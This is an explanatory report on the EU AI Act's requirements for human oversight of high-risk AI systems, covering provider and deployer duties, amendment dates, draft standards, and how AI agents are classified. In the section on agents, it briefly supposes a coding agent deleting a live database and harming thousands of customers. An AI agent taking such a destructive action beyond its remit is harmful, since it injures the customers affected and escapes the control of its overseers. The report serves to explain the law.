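# Legal requirements for human and automated oversight of AI systems in operation

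## Terms, roles and dates in the AI Act

Some laws require people to watch an AI system while it is running and to stop it if it goes wrong. The main example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The Act covers much more than oversight, and its provisions apply in stages. The duty of human oversight for high-risk AI systems is already law but does not apply until 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

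### Watching a system while it runs

Runtime oversight means watching an AI system while it operates, with the power to correct or stop it. Testing happens earlier. For example, the developer of a program that ranks job applications might test it before selling it, by running it on old applications and checking whether the rankings make sense. Half a year later, a recruiter might notice that the program has been ranking everyone with a career gap lower, overrule the rankings and switch it off. This runtime oversight can catch problems that testing could not, because the applicants may no longer resemble those in the test.

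The Act's definitions draw roughly the same line. Testing data serve to confirm a system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. Human oversight belongs to "the period in which they are in use", a phrase from the opening paragraph of the oversight article, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* reproduces with its new dates. (The institute is a nonprofit that hosts an online edition of the Act.)

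Some activities are hard to place on either side of that line. Providers must run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs correcting. This happens after release, but a company can do it remotely and after the fact, without anyone ready to stop a particular decision. Testing in real-world conditions is a temporary trial outside the laboratory, in which a system may deal with real people without legally being on the market.

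Human supervision also differs in whether the system can act without the person. A human in the loop must act before a decision takes effect. For example, a bank's software may recommend refusing a loan, but no letter goes out until an employee signs it. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by default, like a driver who watches the road with a foot near the brake while cruise control holds the car's speed. If the supervisor falls asleep, the bank's letter is not sent, but the car keeps going.

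Article 14 uses neither phrase but allows both arrangements. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For high-risk systems in general, it calls for a way to interrupt the system while it is running, such as a stop button.

An automated overseer is software, either fixed rules or an AI model, that checks another AI system's actions and can flag, block or halt them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists a related measure, "runtime prompt guardrails", among possible safeguards against AI-generated sexual images, but the human-oversight duty calls for oversight by natural persons.

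### A product-safety law

The AI Act takes its basic design from the EU's rules for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer has to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, put a CE marking on it to declare that it does, and monitor it afterwards, while public authorities check that products on the market comply. Much of what the Act requires on oversight therefore concerns how companies build an AI system, and the people who later operate it can use only the controls designed into it.

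Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a firm that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, and the bank that uses it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own scoring system and uses it under its own name is both. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that sell into it, and to providers and deployers outside the EU whose system's output is used there. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems developed and used only for scientific research.

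A company that alters another's system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the system's provider, replacing the original one. Under the 2026 amendments, set out in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption leaves a gap in oversight, because the new provider may have to design supervision for a system whose weak points only the original developer knows.

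The weight of the Act depends on risk. It bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring, and leaves most other AI lightly regulated or not regulated at all. Between these lie the high-risk systems, to which the human-oversight duty attaches. A system can become high-risk in either of two ways:

- Its use appears in Annex III, a list that covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services. The Commission's examples include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.
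- It is a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo assessment by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is the Commission's example.

How the Act applies to a system depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in the instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. The amendments also narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

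Under the amendments, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so a factory robot's maker will have to look there for its oversight duty. For other regulated products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing safety law already gives equal protection. In those cases, it may limit particular AI Act requirements, including Article 14.

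The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, have extra duties, including incident reporting. But Article 14 concerns high-risk systems, and a model is only a component of the system people use. A company that only supplies a model therefore has no human oversight duty under that article, however capable the model is.

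### Showing compliance

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems, with no outside body involved, in every Annex III area except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that national authorities designate. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added.

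The company selling a hiring or credit-scoring tool is the first to judge whether human oversight of the tool is good enough. This keeps costs down, and the Commission can require outside assessment later if self-assessment works badly. Until then, an inadequate oversight design may go unnoticed until an authority investigates or someone is harmed.

A substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

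The law states its requirements in general terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC translate them into technical requirements in harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so others must show that its system falls short. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The rest were still in development, so a provider designing a stop control today has no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow.

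The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. It points providers to a code of practice, which helps them comply but does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, handle most enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also gave it sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions that include systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The second is very large online platforms and search engines, and the AI inside them.

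The AI Office has exclusive powers over the providers of these systems, but over deployers only when they belong to the same group as the provider. For example, if an AI company sells a recruitment assistant that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the employment agency that uses the assistant. If the assistant rejects applicants unlawfully and nobody at the agency intervenes, each authority may know only part of what happened, though the amendments require them to cooperate.

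Providers and deployers of high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties, under the penalty rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. These duties include the provider's obligation to build in human oversight. A group with a turnover of €2 billion can therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000. The maximum for banned practices is higher, at €35 million or 7%. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, which matters because public bodies use some of the most sensitive systems on the Annex III list.

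The AI Office can also inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalty payments on companies that refuse to cooperate. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use the new powers over advanced models had 36 staff.

### What applies when

The EU originally set high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed both dates. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the amendments.

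| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models (also the original high-risk date) |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
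| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including human oversight, for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A fair part of the Act already applies. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, as Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* notes. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from these providers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The transparency duties also apply, including the duty to mark AI-generated content. But the Act does not yet oblige anyone to make a high-risk system open to human supervision.

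Lawmakers justified the delay by citing missing standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to its confirmation that standards and other compliance tools were available, with backstop periods of six and twelve months after that. Parliament and Council refused and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duty will now start even if there is no standard on human oversight, unless lawmakers amend the Act again.

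The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant starting date only if their design changes significantly after that date. One unit lawfully sold before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. For example, a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can still sell the same type and model in 2029 without meeting the human-oversight requirement, as long as the design stays the same. How long a system stays exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. A surgical device may keep its design for years, but software that runs on a general-purpose model can change every few months, and a provider that replaces the underlying model may find it hard to argue that the design is the same. The exemption is not open-ended for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers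 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system has not changed.

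## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The 2026 amendments postponed this duty but did not change its wording. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces the full text. Article 26 adds duties for deployers, whose staff carry out the oversight.

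### Designing for oversight

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. A company that sells exam-scoring software with clear displays and working controls may still have complied with Article 14 even if a school then leaves the screen unattended. Article 26 governs the school's conduct.

The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", which in practice means displays, alerts and controls. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in its guide to Article 14 that the interface suit both technical and non-technical users. In one of its examples, a system proposes amounts of social aid for families. The officials who grant the aid see in plain language how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families received similar proposals. Technicians see the same information in technical terms.

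Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply even when a human oversees the system, so a provider that trained a hiring tool on poor data cannot defend itself by saying that recruiters will catch the bad rankings.

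Oversight must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider may intend its hiring tool to suggest an order for reading applications, but can foresee that busy recruiters will reject everyone below fiftieth place unread. The provider could then design the tool so that recruiters must open an application before they can reject it.

Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A tool that suggests grades to a teacher, who has weeks to reconsider them, needs less oversight than software that controls part of a gas network. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a stop button, or specify that a second nurse at the hospital must check every unusually high dose. In either case,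 the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on the market or into service.

Read literally, "either one or both" would let a provider leave all oversight measures to the deployer, even where a technical control is feasible. But that provider would struggle to comply with the rest of the article, which requires the system to reach the deployer with some way to interrupt it.

*Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, also says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override, and should keep it responsive to its human operator. For example, suppose an AI model calculates the doses for an insulin pump. An instruction to the model never to exceed ten units may fail if the model miscalculates, whereas pump hardware that cannot deliver more than ten units enforces the limit whatever the model calculates. *AI Agents Under EU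 Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar design under cybersecurity, where it lists restricting an agent's privileges outside the generative model among the compliance challenges.

Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation, but they do not create duties. Article 14 does not mention constraints of this kind. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, lists them among the functions the Act calls for, with the same proviso, "where appropriate". A provider that leaves them out has not automatically broken the law, but an authority could still cite the recital when judging whether the provider's measures were adequate for a dangerous system.

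### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. One of the high-risk uses in Annex III, for example, is software that ranks emergency calls by urgency in a call centre where dispatchers send the ambulances.

- They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies. The dispatchers might need to know that the software does worse when a caller speaks through an interpreter. They should also be able to notice if every call from one district suddenly drops down the list.
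- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. After a thousand sensible rankings, a dispatcher may stop listening for signs that the next one is wrong.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that a call is more urgent than 80% of calls, or that there is an 80% chance that the caller needs an ambulance. A dispatcher who confuses the two will misjudge the queue.
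- They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A dispatcher who hears a caller struggling to breathe can send an ambulance even though the software ranked the call low.
- They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. When the supervisor switches off a faulty ranking, the calls might go back to the order in which they arrived. A button that froze the screen with forty callers waiting would stop the software, but not safely.

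Most of these abilities depend on what a provider can supply, such as documentation, displays and controls. Automation bias is harder to address because it is a tendency of the overseer. The provider must enable people to remain aware of this tendency, but they can be aware of it and still give in to it. A warning in the manual might satisfy the Act's wording while doing little to stop a dispatcher at the end of a night shift from relying too much on the system.

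For interpretation, AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result. In its social aid example, the system should be able to show a family the conditions under which it would have accepted their application. These explanations also help the official spot probable errors, such as a trivial change in the family's circumstances that would have tripled the award.

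The provider must enable all five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is unavoidable, since nobody can reverse a dose of insulin after the patient has taken it, and a long explanation of the software's reasoning would slow a dispatcher down during a call. The phrase can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, every high-risk system must offer all five abilities, and the provider can choose only how elaborate to make each one. On the looser reading, the provider may leave out an ability it considers disproportionate, such as a stop control that would be expensive.

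The structure of the article supports something close to the stricter reading. The five abilities are meant to implement the article's earlier paragraphs, so a provider that omits one must still show that people can oversee the system effectively and that the measures match the risk. Courts have not decided the question because the duty does not yet apply.

### Two people for a biometric match

A deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. For example, if a stadium lawfully uses face recognition to find banned fans and the software flags a man, security staff may not remove him because of the match until two qualified people have each confirmed it.

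According to Recital 73, the Act requires two people to check a match because a wrong one can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The two people can come from one organisation or several, and one of them can be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system to log their checks automatically. A second check takes little extra effort under these terms, but it may not add much if the second person can see what the first one decided.

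The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. The exception must be set out in law, so a police force cannot exempt itself, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. But the exception covers uses in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, and a suspect may have less protection in one member state than in another. Defenders of the exception can argue that a second officer at every checkpoint takes staff away from other work. Each legislature decides whether this outweighs the risk of a wrong arrest.

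### What Article 14 leaves open

Except in remote biometric identification, Article 14 allows a high-risk system to act without a person approving each decision, as long as people can monitor, override and stop it. The article sets no deadline for an overseer to respond and no limit on how many systems or decisions one person may supervise, although it does specify how many people must verify a biometric match.

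The AI Act sets no numerical limit that would stop a lender from having one employee supervise software that decides 10,000 applications a day. In an eight-hour shift, the employee would have less than three seconds to read each application. An authority that objected would have to rely on general words such as "effectively" and "commensurate", and the lender might reply that the employee needs to read only the applications that the software marks as doubtful. That reply would be reasonable if most of the software's errors were among those applications, and the lender would need to check whether they were.

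AESIA is stricter and generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions, although it concedes that high volumes often make this impossible. It uses "human on the loop" to mean someone who reviews and reverses actions afterwards, rather than someone who supervises them live. It is wary of this arrangement because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. In its two examples, a doctor validates or adjusts each insulin dose that the system proposes, and an official confirms each family's aid. The guide is not binding, so a provider may choose a looser arrangement if it can show that people can still oversee the system effectively.

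### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, according to SpringLex (2024), an unofficial online copy of the Act.

A hospital that puts an untrained receptionist in charge of triage software does not meet the requirements for competence and training. A bank employee who can see loan refusals but is not allowed to change them lacks authority, even if she knows the software well. An employee who is allowed to change them may still lack authority in practice if her manager reprimands her for every refusal she overturns. Support is the vaguest of these terms, and perhaps the closest the Act comes to a rule on staffing. The lender's single employee with 10,000 applications could be competent, trained and authorised, and still have too little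 time or help to do the job.

Deployers must also take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions for use. They must monitor its operation and keep its logs.

Either the provider or the deployer can therefore cause oversight to fail. Even skilled staff cannot stop a system that the provider built without a stop control, and a well-designed display is useless if the deployer gives nobody time to look at it. A company that is both provider and deployer has both sets of duties.

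### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to implement them. If this is right, a provider could leave an essential oversight measure to deployers, as Article 14 allows, and they could lawfully ignore it.

Their argument rests on how little Article 26 explicitly requires of deployers. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but think this general obligation does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the duty to monitor as requiring only passive observation, and suspension of the system when certain risks arise. They describe the duty to assign competent people as the only explicit obligation relating to oversight. They find such limited requirements hard to justify, since deployers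 are closest to what the system does in the real world.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to set out the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14, including those that help deployers interpret the system's output. Because deployers must follow the instructions, they must also follow these measures. If a credit-scoring tool's instructions state that a trained credit officer must read the file before any refusal, a bank that sends refusals automatically is not following them.

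Article 26(3) supports the same conclusion. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The deployer can therefore decide how to carry out the measures, for instance which employees do it and on which shifts, but the wording would make little sense if the deployer could decide not to carry them out at all. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, lists implementing oversight measures among the deployer's duties, and AESIA's guide states that the deployer must implement what the provider supplies.

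Article 27 has similar wording. It requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe how the deployer is implementing human oversight measures, "according to the instructions for use". Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the requirement to make an assessment has a narrow scope. For example, many private employers that use AI to manage staff do not have to make one.

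Deployers probably have to implement the measures that the instructions clearly require. They must take organisational as well as technical measures to comply with the instructions, and assigning staff to a review is an organisational measure. This is not certain, because Article 26(3) protects a freedom and does not itself impose a duty, and neither VDE nor AESIA can settle what the law means. A deployer might also argue that instructions for "use" cover how to operate a product, and that hiring a team of reviewers goes beyond operating it.

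The criticism still holds in a narrower form, because the Act leaves much of the content of the deployer's duty to the provider, which will not be there when the system is running. The duty is only as specific as the provider's instructions, as Gardhouse and colleagues themselves observe about monitoring. If the credit-scoring tool's instructions call only for "adequate human review", the bank could comply with almost any arrangement. A provider that wants to sell its tool as labour-saving has a commercial reason to write something that vague, while one worried about being blamed for accidents may fill the instructions with checks that few customers have the staff to perform.

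### How a provider would show compliance

Providers preparing for December 2027 have little official guidance on Article 14. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will follow.

The technical detail is supposed to come from a harmonised standard. Until early 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and both AESIA's guide and the paper by Nannini and colleagues refer to that draft. The version that went out for comment in May, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments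 until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity, unlike the quality-management standard, EN 18286. The Commission announced the publication of that standard's reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The table of contents published by DIN indicates that the draft addresses several questions Article 14 leaves open. Part of the draft links oversight to risk management and includes clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on overload, and on cases where human intervention in real time is technically infeasible. This suggests that providers would work out how quickly a person must react in each risk scenario, instead of applying one figure to all systems. A person might have days to respond when a system sorts job applications,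 but too little time to reach a button when a system controls machinery.

The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by alerts, and retrospective review. Retrospective review fits poorly with AESIA's advice, which discourages relying on later correction in high-risk uses. It may suit a system whose decisions take effect slowly, such as one that proposes school places for the following autumn, but it cannot protect someone whom a machine injures immediately. Much will depend on when the final standard allows a provider to rely on retrospective review.

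The draft also has clauses on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with conditions for using them and limits on residual risk. These could make it harder for providers to pass awkward safety problems on to their customers. But they would not fully close the gap that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, because the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI's page for the same draft. For biometric identification, the draft has clauses on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent of each other, which would address the problem of a second reviewer simply copying the first.

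Choices like the reaction timeframe affect people's rights as well as engineering, but the public has had a limited view of how the standards bodies make them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the committee's members come largely from industry and that civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. Nannini and colleagues explain that confidentiality restrictions covered the early working drafts. DIN sells the published draft from €105.20. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

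Until the standard is final, AESIA's guide is one of the more practical documents available. It came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and authorities test the Act's requirements together. AESIA last revised it in December 2025 and plans to update it for the 2026 amendments. Its most distinctive measure is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether users notice. For example, the insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in staff training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could harm a patient.

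AESIA also recommends that the system record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally decided. An authority could use these records to see how often overseers changed anything. But if a doctor accepted all of 5,000 proposed doses, the records alone would not show whether the system was very good or the doctor had stopped checking. Whatever the level of autonomy, the guide calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a business continuity plan for restoring the process that depended on the system. The provider's manuals should describe the stop mechanism, and the deployer should document the chosen level of autonomy and the procedures for it.

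A company could assemble all these documents and still have overseers who miss obvious errors. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that checklists and quality thresholds work better for requirements such as documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy than for effective human oversight. An assessor can quickly use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. Finding out whether the oversight works requires testing real people with the real system, which costs more and may need repeating when the software, staff or workload changes.

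The forced-error mode is a modest version of such a test. A hospital could insert 20 wrong doses into 200 proposals and count how many the doctors catch. They would probably catch more than in ordinary work, because doctors are likely to look harder for mistakes in a training session. The draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, but Article 14 sets no pass mark, so a provider whose doctors caught 14 of the 20 could not tell from the Act whether that was enough.

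## When an AI agent falls under these duties

An AI agent plans and takes actions through tools such as email, databases or payments, with few human approvals. The AI Act doesn't define agents or have a category for them, but it still covers them, according to the European Commission's online Q&A entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and because it usually also has an interface, it counts as an AI system. The rules for both models and systems therefore apply.

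Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left out a separate category for AI agents. Lawmakers defined an AI system by what it does so that they would not have to amend the definition whenever engineers found a new way to build one. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment and can influence their surroundings. It therefore includes both an agent that asks permission before sending each email and one that works unattended overnight.

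The duties often fall on different companies. The developer of the underlying model is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider is responsible for the system, including designing it for human oversight if the agent is high-risk.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office is following developments and has invited bids for technical help, including with evaluating the safety and security of agents.

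### Purpose, not autonomy

An agent's freedom to act does not make it high-risk. A coding agent may take a task description, write the program, test it, fix the errors and install it on a company's servers without asking anyone. Nannini and colleagues list the Act's transparency rules among the laws that apply to such an agent. If the code becomes part of a digital product, they add the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for those products. They do not list the high-risk requirements. A program that only ranks CVs must meet all of the high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

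An agent can change category when its provider markets it for another purpose. If the coding agent's provider also advertises it for rating programmers by the quality of their code, it becomes a tool for evaluating workers, which is an Annex III use. Checking invoices does not make an accounting agent high-risk, but judging whether a customer is creditworthy does.

This makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs, loans or benefits, since a crude ranking can lose someone a job as easily as a sophisticated one. It is less convincing for harm that an agent's actions cause directly. A coding agent that deletes a live database may hurt thousands of customers. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard on AI cybersecurity lists open-ended code execution as a risk, but that standard supports a requirement that applies only to high-risk systems.

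### The draft classification guidelines

Whether an agent falls under these duties therefore depends largely on how authorities establish its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the Commission's interpretation. They consist of three documents, covering general principles, regulated products and the Annex III uses. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

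Companies could comment on the draft guidelines until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission's list of planned guidance, also promises guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Those guidelines and the ones on the high-risk requirements also appear to be outstanding.

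The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. For example, a provider could not rely on a ban on recruitment in its terms if its home page showed a satisfied HR manager using the system.

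Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as much-needed clarity, because it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by describing its agent's purpose narrowly. But a provider could argue that the Commission is inferring an intention the provider never had from the fact that a use was foreseeable. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and the draft itself places reasonably foreseeable misuse outside that purpose. The Commission's best reply is that a company advertising an agent for every office task intends it for all of them, including hiring.

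A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person approves every output, because the approval does not change the system's purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a matching tool whose scores recruiters may override, which is still high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. If adding a reviewer removed high-risk status, a provider could avoid the duty of human oversight by promising some review, without anyone checking whether it worked.

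Human involvement can still matter indirectly. The Act exempts Annex III systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or that improve work a person has already finished. It also exempts systems that detect patterns in past decisions, provided they don't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. In the draft's recruitment examples, software that organises information from CVs into a searchable database or schedules interviews is exempt, but software that scores applicants is not. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how someone will perform at work. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that authorities have a procedure for correcting a wrong classification.

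**Agentic and interconnected systems.** A provider might split recruitment among several agents, one to extract qualifications, another to compare them with the job description and a third to invite the selected candidates. Under the draft, authorities would treat the agents as one system if their joint purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person. The agent that sends invitations could be exempt on its own, but not as part of this combination. A component is excluded only if it is separable and does not contribute to the decision.

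The draft is not quite consistent here. One paragraph covers linked agents only if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A later one appears to deny the exemption to any component of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the later paragraph would cover an agent that only files invoices if it were connected to a recruitment system. The narrower paragraph fits better with the Act's focus on purpose, and the Commission should clarify in the final version which one it means.

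### An office agent that screens applicants

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that reads email, edits documents and books meetings. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose model. A retailer licenses it, connects it to the inbox where applications for shop jobs arrive, and tells it to pick the best 20 of 400 applicants.

Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use. Who counts as the provider depends largely on how the software company described its product. If it advertised the agent for any office task and did not exclude recruitment, the draft would treat the agent as high-risk from the day it went on sale. The software company is then the provider and must have built in the means of oversight. The retailer is the deployer, so it must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the agent.

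If the software company consistently excluded recruitment, the retailer has given the agent a new purpose, and Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr describes a similar case, in which a company sends a general-purpose system a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The change of purpose is enough, even if the company has not altered the technology. The retailer must carry out a conformity assessment and make sure that people can understand, override and stop the agent. It also has the deployer's duties, because it uses the agent itself.

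Article 25 lists two other ways to become a provider. One is to put one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, as a recruitment agency might do with a screening agent it resells. The other is to substantially modify a high-risk system.

Article 25's rule on new purposes applies to systems that have not been classified as high-risk. If a careless software company advertised its agent for everything but never classified it as high-risk, an authority might therefore try to hold the retailer responsible as well. The retailer could answer that it did not change the agent's purpose, which already included recruitment. That seems the better reading, but a cautious customer would ask the software company how it classified the agent before giving the agent any job applications.

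The retailer may also struggle to get help. If the software company clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it does not have to help a new provider. Schnurr points out that another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of components and tools for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will give. That paragraph has no such exemption, and it is unclear whether the software company can rely there on having ruled out high-risk uses. The Act also does not seem to require the retailer to tell the software company about the new use, so a supplier with thousands of customers may never find out.

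The retailer's legal status is harder to determine when nobody there decides to use the agent for recruitment. An HR employee might ask it to summarise a few CVs, then compare the applicants' degrees and experience, and finally say who looks strongest. Schnurr finds it unclear when such use makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems.

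The Commission's recruitment examples suggest a rough line between presenting facts and judging people. The summaries are probably on the safe side of that line, although one that leaves out half of someone's experience may already influence the decision. Asking for the strongest applicant crosses the line, but one employee's question may not mean that the retailer has changed the agent's intended purpose. It would be harder for the retailer to argue that the purpose is unchanged if every recruiter asked the same question every day and the managers knew.

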